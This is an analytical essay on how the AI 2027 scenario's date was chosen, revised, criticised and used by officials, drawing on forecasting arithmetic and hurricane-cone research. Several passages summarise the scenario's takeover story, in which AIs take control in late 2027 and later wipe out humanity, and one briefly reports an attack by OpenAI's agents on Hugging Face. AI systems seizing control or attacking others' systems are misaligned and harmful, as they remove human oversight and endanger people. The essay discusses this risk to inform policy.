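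Another forum reader argued that, with medians of 2028 and 2031, the authors should have set the story in 2029 or 2030, and said that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". The reader feared that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point. Someone else replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

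Choosing the most likely year doesn't seem dishonest in itself. A dated story needs a year, and the authors would have been less likely to get it right if they had used a median year instead. Lifland gave AGI a 20–25% chance by the end of 2027, so that year wasn't a remote possibility for him. But most people who see a year in a title want to know when to expect the event, and the authors' answers to that question were later than 2027.

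Lifland told AXRP that readers had focused on timelines more than the team expected, partly because of the name. He thought this was mostly good because many people had come to see that AGI could arrive quickly, although some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. He was more disappointed that few people had written good alternative scenarios. Attention to the date may leave less for the rest of the story, which is a drawback even if every reader understands the date correctly.

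### The revisions

A forecaster who revises her forecast hasn't necessarily failed. If she is going to learn anything in the next year, her forecast will probably change, and if it never does, she is ignoring evidence. She can't know in advance whether new evidence will, on balance, make her forecast earlier or later, because if she knew, she would already have changed it.

For example, suppose she gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. She knows that next year's models will be either impressive, which would raise her probability to 70%, or disappointing, which would lower it to 20%. To be consistent, she must give the impressive models a 40% chance, since 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. She therefore thinks her probability is more likely to fall than to rise, but the rise would be larger (30 points rather than 20), so her expected change is zero. If she expected an average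 fall of ten points, she should lower her forecast to 30% today.

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2027, but only loosely to medians, which also move later as years pass without AGI. The probability of a fixed event is therefore a fairer test of the authors. Kokotajlo put his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40% in April 2025 and, according to Lifland, at 20% in early 2026. In November 2026 the team's figures for the same deadline were 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A critic who wrote in January 2026 that the forecast was steadily collapsing would have been wrong within a year.

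The AI Futures Project's record of the two men's medians begins long before this dispute. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 at the end of 2022. (The first two are rough conversions from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.) Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in 2022, then fell in four more steps to 2031. Neither man's median moved clearly later except between February 2025 and January 2026.

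This long record suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland may have reacted too slowly to new evidence, which is the opposite of the mistake Marcus had in mind. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times in a row and Lifland's five times, though this can also happen to a good forecaster during a surprising period. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He had also been discounting early dates because he thought people who work on AI are biased towards them.

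The medians moved more than the most likely years did. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that his and Kokotajlo's most likely years for AGI were still around 2028 or 2029, though his median was 2035 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Evidence that AI may take decades can add a lot of probability to distant years without changing which year is most likely. The most likely year, the statistic the authors preferred for the title, would therefore have shown a delay of only a year or two when newspapers were reporting seven.

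"Moving the goalposts" is a separate accusation because it means changing what counts as success. The authors have made two changes that could have this effect. They replaced the Superhuman Coder with the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to build, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A new date will look too early if it is compared with an old one without allowing for these changes. The authors announced both changes and did not alter the story's dates, so critics can still judge them by the original dates.

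The gap between the story and the forecast does make AI 2027 harder to evaluate. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's comparison of the story with events, complained that it was "annoying" to evaluate a scenario whose authors kept saying that they expected things to go more slowly. The authors look prescient if events keep up with the story, and can point to their later medians if events fall behind. Scoring the probabilities they gave avoids this problem.

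### How much the end of 2027 can settle

In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic who considered the scenario "way off" imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right, and so put some predictions on record. Among them were that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of that year and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. Recording predictions is a good habit, but the outcome will justify less gloating than it might seem to.

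The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. It is the probability the first forecast gave that outcome divided by the probability the second gave it. Suppose one person gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 20%, close to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's figures at publication. If AGI arrives by then, the outcome favours the first forecast by 40 to 20, or 2 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the second by 80 to 60, or only 4 to 3. The table also includes an invented critic who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the same date.

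| Forecasts compared | If AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 2 to 1 for the 40% forecast | 4 to 3 for the 20% forecast |
| 40% and 2% | 20 to 1 for the 40% forecast | About 1.6 to 1 for the 2% forecast |

If someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 while the other gives it 20%, they should favor the second by 57% to 43% if the year passes without AGI. It would take eleven independent failures of this kind to bring the odds to 20 to 1. The outcome could discredit a critic who is confident AGI won't arrive in 2027 much more than either forecaster. AGI that year would nearly refute her, while its absence would support her only slightly.

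These odds also depend on both sides agreeing about what happened. Both could claim to have won if an AI did all of a company's research but fell short of top experts in some other fields, because it would be a Superhuman AI Researcher but not TED-AI.

*Checking in on AI-2027* said in October 2025 that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 had been "substantially vindicated". The scenario had predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, scored 62% and 82%. The post concluded that reality was only weeks behind the scenario.

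Commenters disputed the arithmetic. The story had been out for only about six months, so by one estimate a one-month delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. One commenter noted that the 62% came from a revised version of OSWorld. The commenter also calculated that AIs had improved by about two percentage points a month on SWE-bench, when the forecast required three, and suggested that "AI 2029" or later would fit the data better. The reader who wrote the post corrected the comparison of the two OSWorld versions but maintained that they were similarly difficult. The reader estimated that if progress stayed 25% behind the story, the events it places in January 2027 would happen around June.

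The more serious problem is that the sceptics had expected much the same thing. One commenter said that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have made a much larger error about scores a few months ahead. Another, a self-described hardcore sceptic, had no major objection to the story before the start of 2027, when Agent-2 makes human researchers helpful but no longer necessary. If believers and sceptics both thought a score of about 80% was likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the score is almost no evidence about whether superintelligence will follow in 2027. It is evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2025. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are much more informative, because the two sides disagreed about those.

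### The timelines model

titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course when the scenario kept spreading. What bothered titotal was that people took the story seriously because of the research behind it, and that part of this research was, in titotal's view, "pretty bad". The critique covers only the timelines supplement. It has most to say about one assumption, that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take 10% less time than the last.

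In the simpler of the two models, if T is the length of the first doubling and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/a. The authors' first doubling takes 4.5 months and a is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, around December 2028. Lifland required a horizon of ten years of work, but raising that to a million years would have moved the date by less than eight months. The formula breaks down after the 45th month, and titotal found that it gives a complex number for the time horizon in 2030.

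The model stops using the curve once the AI is good enough, so it never reaches the nonsensical part. But the example shows that the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed speedup. A Reddit user confirmed this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter. The model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date for a Superhuman Coder was still the middle of 2026. This matters because the authors defended their title year as the most likely one, and the most likely date in this forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

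The original version also gave no range of uncertainty for the 10%. titotal thought the arguments for it were weak. One was that AI companies had begun to release their models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this should make the true trend slower than it looks, because earlier release dates move the recent points on the graph closer together. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

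Lifland's more basic reason for expecting a speedup is that an AI better than the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the trend must steepen eventually, but not that it will do so by 2027. When AXRP's host asked why the curve should go to infinity then and not in 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He had set the strength of the speedup mainly from his own judgment of how much harder some tasks are than others, and partly from how well the curve fitted past data.

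In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes and acknowledged several more. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter was not typical of the model's output, and that they should have explained that even the "exponential" version speeds up once AI helps with research. Lifland also apologised for updating the forecast on the website without announcing it. A note in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement now says that the changes "noticeably but not greatly" lengthened his timelines.

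The authors defended their conclusion. The updated models gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a Superhuman Coder, but still a 25–40% chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027. They said that someone who was very confident the trend would not speed up by itself, but agreed with the rest of the model, would still get a chance of more than 10%. They also argued that their model was the least bad one available, and invited critics to build a better one.

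*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that addressing all the issues raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. Another version of the reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, says the main correction from titotal's critique made a difference of about nine months. The authors then replaced the model, and the AI Futures Project reported that the new one, released in December 2025, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one.

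One reader of the first reply objected that the technical details now looked like "free parameters fine-tuned to support the authors' intuitions", which the reader considered a different kind of evidence from an extrapolation of existing trends. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and that having so many adjustable inputs was a good reason to distrust the forecast. He considered adding a prominent disclaimer, but worried that people outside the field would then dismiss a model he still found informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

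The critique undermines the model much more than the choice of year, which Kokotajlo had made before the model existed. But few readers knew this. They saw a year in the title and a detailed model with a median of 2027 in a supplement, and could reasonably suppose that the year came from the model. Once the authors had corrected the model, it no longer supported that year, and the remaining support was the opinion of some experienced forecasters that 2027 was quite possible.

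The authors returned to 2027 in November 2026, but that doesn't show the old curve was sound either, because they relied on a different model and on evidence that nobody had when titotal wrote the critique.

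## How officials used the date, and which number a policy decision needs

About seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, Douthat interviewed US vice president JD Vance in Rome, partly about AI (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Antena 3, retelling a Guardian article, reported that Vance "appeared" to refer to AI 2027 when he discussed the AI arms race between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, state as fact that he read it.

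An official can read a scenario without accepting its date or acting on it. There is much more public evidence that officials read AI 2027 than that they cited its date, treated that date as firm, or changed a policy because of it.

Vance treated a pause as at least conceivable if AI began to escape human control, but he worried that it would weaken America's position against China. Some readers of AI 2027 thought this showed the scenario hadn't persuaded him. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president hadn't dismissed the idea. He was responding to the race and the risk of losing control, not to the year. When he did give a number on AI timing, in an interview with The Blaze, it was for America's lead over China: "probably 12 months, maybe two years". That estimate doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty.

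A White House adviser felt misled on learning that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start, which is the clearest sign that anyone in government cared about the year itself. The adviser had evidently taken 2027 as the authors' expectation, but the reaction doesn't show that the adviser shared it or that anyone in the White House planned around it. Kokotajlo had told Douthat in May 2025 that his forecast was "more like 2028 instead of 2027", but the interview's headline named 2027.

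### Parliament and Congress

Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, raised AI 2027 in the House of Lords on 22 January 2026, a few weeks after newspapers reported that its authors had pushed back their forecast. According to Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, he asked how the government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The only date he mentioned was the one in the title. Lord Leong, answering for the government, described the work of the AI Security Institute and didn't mention the scenario. When Baroness Ritchie asked for a timetable for laws on superintelligence, he didn't give one.

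Others in the Lords that winter used different dates. In a debate on 8 January, one speaker feared that Britain had "only, say, five years" to protect itself from superintelligence, or until about the start of 2031 (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, a minister, did not commit to a date and said that there was a lot of debate about the path and pace of AI development (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

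One exchange shows a date becoming firmer as people repeated it, though the date was 2030, not the one in AI 2027. On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked in the House of Lords when superintelligence would come (Hansard, 2026). In the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister, Lord Leong, answered that some experts believed AI "could" exceed humans by 2030. A peer's follow-up question then described this as "expected" within a couple of years, which also shortened the wait from up to four years to about two.

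Members of Congress were also more interested in the danger than in the year. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing in June 2025, less than three months after the scenario was published, and the transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was drafting an AGI Safety Act, and Representative Jill Tokuda, who called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research. This is the central idea of AI 2027, but many others had written about it too.

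Lawmakers could also have heard "2027" from other sources. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Georgetown University's CSET, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded within a day, but neither repeated his date in the remarks it quotes. At a House roundtable that April, Representative Maxwell Frost had described a much slower disaster, in which Congress fails to set sensible rules "and then we fast forward ten years, and the house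 is on fire", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI companies could automate AI research "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). He didn't mention AI 2027 in his five-minute statement. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was already investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, so the hearing is poor evidence that the scenario's date had moved anyone to act. Kokotajlo also called for transparency and a slower pace of development at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

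There is little evidence that officials treated 2027 as a firm date, and nothing in these records connects the date to a particular law or budget. Officials mostly used AI 2027 in public to describe what could go wrong, though they may have planned around the date in private.

### The chance of being too late

Kokotajlo gave the senators a more useful kind of number than the one in his title. Someone deciding whether to pass a law needs to know the probability that AI will reach the milestone before the law can take effect, rather than the most likely year of arrival or the median forecast.

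The most likely year doesn't show how probable it is that AGI will arrive before a policy takes effect. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both considered 2027 to be at or near the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo later recalled putting the chance of arrival by the end of that year at about 40%, and Lifland put it at 20–25%. The median can be even more misleading. An official who heard that Lifland's median was 2031 might think that a law taking effect at the end of 2027 had three years to spare, even though Lifland saw at least a one-in-five chance that AGI would arrive by then.

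Suppose that in April 2025 a government starts work on a law that will require independent safety tests from the end of 2027. It can introduce a stopgap almost immediately, such as a temporary agreement with the leading AI companies. The stopgap costs 1 unit and, for simplicity, fully protects the country until the law takes effect. Without the stopgap, the government suffers a loss if AGI arrives before the law takes effect. The table shows the average loss for two possible sizes of that loss.

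| | 40% chance of AGI before the law takes effect | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law is in time | 60% | 80% |
| Average loss without the stopgap, if being late costs 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average loss without the stopgap, if being late costs 20 | 8 | 4 |

The stopgap is worthwhile if the loss from being late is more than 1/p times its cost, where p is the probability of being late. That threshold is 2.5 times the cost at 40%, 5 times at 20%, and 50 times for a critic who gives AGI only a 2% chance of arriving by then. If the loss is 3 times the cost, the government should pay for the stopgap at 40% but not at 20%. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the stopgap is well worth paying for at either 40% or 20%, and the government doesn't need to settle which forecaster is right.

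These thresholds double for a stopgap that works only half the time. If the stopgap takes until July 2027 to set up, it can't help with arrivals before then, so the government should count only the probability of arrival between July and December.

Short timelines favour measures that start quickly over measures that take years. The law is useless if it comes too late, so a higher chance of early arrival makes it less valuable. If the law costs 1 unit, its benefit when it is in time must be at least 1.67 units to justify it when the chance of early arrival is 40%, but only 1.25 units when the chance is 20%.

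The loss is the hardest number to estimate. If it includes human extinction, almost any probability of being late will justify almost any stopgap that works, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose. People then disagree about whether the stopgap would reduce the danger and whether it could do harm of its own. Vance's worry about China is an objection of this kind, and it would matter just as much if everyone agreed about the date.

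Policy lead times can be long. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, but there was little sign that the first federal law overseeing them would pass soon, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anton Leicht, a guest on ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, expected serious policy only from the Congress that begins in 2027. If that Congress passes a law in its first year and companies get a year to comply, the law would take effect in 2028. Under the forecast Kokotajlo gave the Senate, a law taking effect at the end of 2028 would have about an even chance of being too late to govern the automation of AI research.

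The official also has to choose the right milestone, because a measure can become useless well before the disaster it was meant to prevent. In AI 2027 humanity dies out in mid-2030, but Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's point of no return is in late 2027. After that, the AIs are in control and are only waiting until they can manage without people. A government that planned its measures around the 2030 date would be more than two years late.

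### Two planning mistakes

When a median moves later, an official could have good reason to cancel an expensive precaution with a modest benefit, but not to stop preparing altogether. As Kokotajlo's median moved later, his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from about 40% to 20%. In the example above, this raises the benefit needed to justify the stopgap from 2.5 times its cost to 5 times. If an official had stopped preparing in January 2026 because of the later median, by November she would have faced a forecast of 35–65% for the same deadline, with ten fewer months to prepare. Lifland's forecasts would have surprised her even more. Zvi reports that Lifland wrote in November that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from around 2030 to 2027.

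The opposite mistake is to rely on TED-AI arriving in 2027. A government might pass emergency powers that expire that December, or spend its whole safety budget in one year. The authors' forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also means a 35–65% chance that it will come later or never, even if nobody slows development down. A plan that needs it to arrive in 2027 would fail then.

Zvi warned in November 2026 that people should be prepared for AI to advance far faster in 2027 than in earlier years, possibly reaching superintelligence. He said that a plan that presumes more time is "not a good plan", and neither is one that presumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

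Preparing for early arrival first can still be sensible. Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs felt less pressing to him because people could deal with them later. The same reasoning applies to late arrival. A government that prepares for 2027 and turns out to have until 2035 can use the extra eight years to improve its plan, but only if it still has the money, legal powers and public trust when 2028 begins.

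A dated story can help to find weaknesses in a plan. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo recommended gaming out how officials would carry out a plan, because many plans fail under close examination. AI 2027 is useful for this even to an official who thinks its date is unlikely. But it covers only one date, so she should also try the plan in a story where AGI arrives in the 2030s.

### Whether the forecast already includes government action

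An official also needs to know what a forecast assumes governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 if governments do nothing, and a 10% chance if they intervene effectively. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so his overall forecast is 30%.

The forecaster's 30% is lower than the risk of doing nothing because he thought the official might act. If he tells her only "30%", she may mistake it for the risk of doing nothing. She will then think that intervening lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 10%, when it really lowers it by 40, from 50% to 10%. She might decide that intervening isn't worthwhile.

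In his statement to the Senate, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, then asked the government to intervene to slow progress towards automated research. One of his proposals was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. He didn't say whether the 50% already allowed for a chance that the government would intervene. The forecasts his team had published in August were clearer, because they explicitly assumed that nobody would slow development down.

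A forecast that assumes AI development isn't slowed is the right starting point for someone deciding whether to slow it, because it describes what she would be preventing. It may exaggerate the risk for someone with no power over the pace, such as a city official planning for job losses, because companies or other governments might slow down anyway. She would need to lower the forecast to reflect how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If the forecast already allowed for a slowdown, this adjustment would count that possibility twice.

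The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments do act. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. The scenario describes what the authors think should happen. An official who read the title as another delay to the forecast would be mistaken, since superintelligence comes that late in the story only because governments agreed to slow it down.

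## What research shows about communicating uncertain dates

People tend to find an event more likely when it comes with a story about how it happens, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments. They also tend to focus on the most definite part of a forecast, which researchers in Florida have studied in how people read hurricane maps. Both tendencies matter for a scenario with a year in its title, such as AI 2027.

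### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely to come true. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that people's estimates often break this rule.

Researchers asked 245 students in Canada about events in the coming year. Some estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

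Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%.

Each participant saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. Most readers of AI 2027 are in a similar position because they read the story without first estimating how likely its ending is.

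Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start by judging how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, which is an easier question. A reader of AI 2027 may likewise ask whether superintelligence would soon follow from Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research, and decide that it would. But she learns little about the date from this unless she also asks how likely Agent-4 is to exist by September 2027.

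Stories also make delays easy to overlook. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally likely outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A late arrival of AGI is the second kind of outcome. A war, a chip shortage, a new law or a research dead end may each be unlikely, and none has a chapter in AI 2027, but together they could easily add years.

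The experiments don't show how large this effect is for AI 2027. Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would provoke the error, and the probabilities were tiny. A story can triple an estimate of 0.14%, but tripling an estimate of 40% would put it above 100%. Other psychologists attribute part of the effect to how people understand words such as "and" or "probable" in conversation.

Raising an estimate after reading a story is not always a mistake. AI 2027 introduces a real possibility to a reader who had never considered that AIs might automate AI research. She makes a mistake only if she thinks superintelligence in 2027 by this route is more likely than superintelligence in 2027 by any route at all.

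Changing the wording of a question can reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Only 25% made this error when other students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

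Forecasters can use this wording too. AI 2027 could have stated on its front page that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in about 40 of 100 possible futures, based on the 40% probability that Kokotajlo later gave. The wording may work less well here, because the 100 futures are imaginary.

### The line in the hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone showing where the storm's centre may go. In 2004 the cone's width came from the agency's average forecast error over the previous ten years, and about one storm in three moved outside the cone. A thin black line down the middle marked the forecast track. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) examined how people read the map in 2004, when four hurricanes struck Florida.

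For more than a day before Hurricane Charley came ashore, the forecast line ran over Tampa Bay. At 2 pm on 13 August it moved south to Charlotte County, and less than two hours later the storm hit the county with winds of 145 miles an hour. Charlotte County had been inside the forecast cone for four days, but many residents hadn't left. Further south, in Fort Myers, an earlier shift of the line towards Tampa had led some people to think they were safe.

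A government survey after the storm found that 53% of people in the most exposed areas around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar areas on the southwest coast, where Charley came ashore. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading directly for them. Broad and colleagues did not claim that the line caused this difference. Official notices, the strength of the storm, housing and even pets also affect whether people leave.

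Broad and colleagues also read 101 articles from 14 Florida newspapers. In 42% of them, someone advised the public not to focus on the line. Another 35% tried to explain what the line meant, mostly in ways the researchers thought wouldn't help much. One newspaper called it "the most likely forecast track".

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained their title similarly when they added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year". Both explanations are correct, but neither gives the probability of any other outcome.

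The problem was worse for 2027 because the year was near the early end of Lifland's range. The hurricane line ran down the middle of the cone, so people who trusted it too much were overconfident but had no particular reason to expect the storm too far north or south. Someone who took 2027 as the team's expectation would have been overconfident and also had a date several years earlier than Lifland's.

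The Weather Service later asked the public to choose between three designs. Of the 962 respondents, 540 preferred the original map, 201 preferred coloured circles and 121 preferred a version with dots but no line. One respondent complained that he had mentally joined the dots into a track anyway. The respondents were volunteers interested in hurricane maps, so they don't represent the public. Still, the most popular design was the one that had confused people, which is a reason not to judge a format by its popularity.

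*Cone of Uncertainty*, a review from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, records that the Hurricane Center offered a map without the line in 2007 and made that version the default on its website in 2009. The Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty,’ study shows. Time for a change?* reports a more recent study showing that the confusion continued.

The edge of a range can also mislead people. A presentation by Eosco quotes Broad and colleagues' conclusion that some people just outside the hurricane forecast cone wrongly thought they were safe, so a graphic meant to show uncertainty "may have had the opposite effect". Readers could make the same mistake with AI forecasts by taking the 10% and 90% dates as the earliest and latest possible.

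### How AI differs from a hurricane

The Hurricane Center can measure its past forecast errors and adjust the cone. According to the Miami Herald, it now recalculates the cone every year, and the cone has shrunk dramatically since 2003 as forecasts have improved. There is no such record for predictions of when AGI will arrive, because it arrives at most once. An author's 80% range is therefore a judgement, and may be much too narrow or too wide.

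People can also agree on where a hurricane came ashore, but they may disagree for months about whether an Automated Coder (AC) exists. That depends on how an AI company would choose between its engineers and its AI. No company is likely to make that choice just to settle a forecast, so observers will have to infer what it would prefer.

A warning about AI, unlike one about a hurricane, could change whether the predicted event happens, because governments or companies might respond by slowing development. If the forecast omits the condition "if nobody slows development", a warning that succeeded in this way would look like a false alarm.

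AI forecasts also stay in circulation much longer than hurricane forecasts. A new hurricane map replaces the old one within hours, but in October 2026 a website still gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for AGI, long after his forecast had moved. Neither the experiments nor the hurricane study tested how people interpret a forecast of a year. They show which mistakes to look for, but finding out how common those mistakes are would require testing AI 2027's title and charts on readers.

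### A footnote, a chart and a table

Florida's forecasters repeatedly warned people that the forecast track was imprecise, but many still relied on the line. A caveat in a footnote, like the one in AI 2027, will probably do even less to correct the impression given by a year in a title.

Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 chart is much more informative. It shows a probability curve for each of three authors, so readers can immediately see how much they disagree.

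Its weakness is that readers may look first at the peak of the curve, which marks the most likely date. A cumulative chart, which shows the chance that an AC exists by each date, has no peak. An official can also find her deadline on the chart and read off the probability.

The history of medians that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 compares the same statistic for the same person over time, which the newspapers had failed to do. But a list of medians doesn't show the spread, and it draws attention to each change of direction.

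Hurricane forecasters avoid large shifts from one forecast to the next so that they don't send contradictory signals to emergency services, which act on each forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland could smooth their published medians for the same reason, and would probably look steadier. But the medians would then no longer match their beliefs, and officials would be relying on old evidence without knowing it. It would be better to publish the probability for one fixed deadline next to the median, because this shows how much a revision matters for decisions.

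Probability words need the same consistency. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post recommended a fixed vocabulary in which each word stands for a stated range of probabilities. If "likely" meant 60–80% in every update, for example, readers wouldn't have to guess whether the authors had become more confident.

### The headline of November 2026

The update of 10 November 2026 was called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

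"Looks like" does express some doubt, and its meaning is close to "likely". Kokotajlo used a similar phrase when he announced the update, writing that "it seems like" the explosion would happen in 2027. But people can easily drop these phrases when they repeat the claim, leaving only "will happen in 2027".

The title also refers to a different event from the one forecast. If the first SAR arrives in December 2027, the forecast will be correct, but most of the intelligence explosion could still take place in 2028. A bet on the title would also be hard to settle, because the explosion is a process with no agreed beginning or end. Zvi made this point about recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, although he found it useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun.

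The missing condition could have gone in the page's description, the short text that often appears under a title in search results and link previews. The team instead used it to say that they "wanted to get this post out quickly given the urgency of the topic". Someone who saw only the preview would have read a date and a claim of urgency, but no probability or mention of a slowdown.

Even a well-informed reader shortened the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had already written an explainer of METR's report, the main evidence for the update. He correctly gave the team's forecast as a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. His next sentence says that, in short, "they predict superintelligence in 2027". (It has a footnote, as the "best guess" sentence in AI 2027 did.)

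A chance of 35–65% doesn't make 2027 more likely than a later date, and the team's definition of superintelligence is much more demanding than TED-AI. Tadepalli's own argument shows why the milestones need separate names. He pointed out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while many sceptics expect the next step, from a SAR to an AI that matches experts in every field, to be slow for reasons such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. Readers can't see this disagreement in a headline about "the intelligence explosion".

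Vague milestones confuse readers even when the dates are precise. After the update, Lifland posted that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. According to Zvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said in the discussion that such language was confusing, because some people use it to mean human extinction and others use it for milder outcomes, such as a gradual loss of influence.

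### Whether to give a plain warning

There is a good case for a blunt title. The authors believed that AI companies were not on track to make a SAR safe, that China could probably steal the method for training one, and that the whole industry urgently needed to pause. If they were right, it would have been a serious failure to choose a careful title and have nobody read the report.

Hurricane forecasters also lean towards caution. They are slow to cancel a warning when a storm seems to be turning away, because people can die if a warning is missed. Some people said they would have left for a direct hit, which suggests that a definite threat moves some people more than a possible one. A headline that lists percentiles would also lose readers without training in statistics, who may be the people the authors most need to reach.

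One argument against the headline is that the authors did their modelling in a hurry, and neither Zvi nor Naam fully accepted their forecasts. Another is that if "likely" means 60%, the headline will be wrong two times in five even if the authors' judgement is perfect. If it is wrong, people who remember only the title would have a reason to ignore the next warning.

This is a strong argument against "will", but a much weaker one against plain language. The team could have written "AI Will Probably Automate AI Research in 2027 Unless We Slow Down", which is only one word longer than the actual headline and includes the milestone, the uncertainty and the condition. It is also a more useful warning, because readers learn from it that they can do something.

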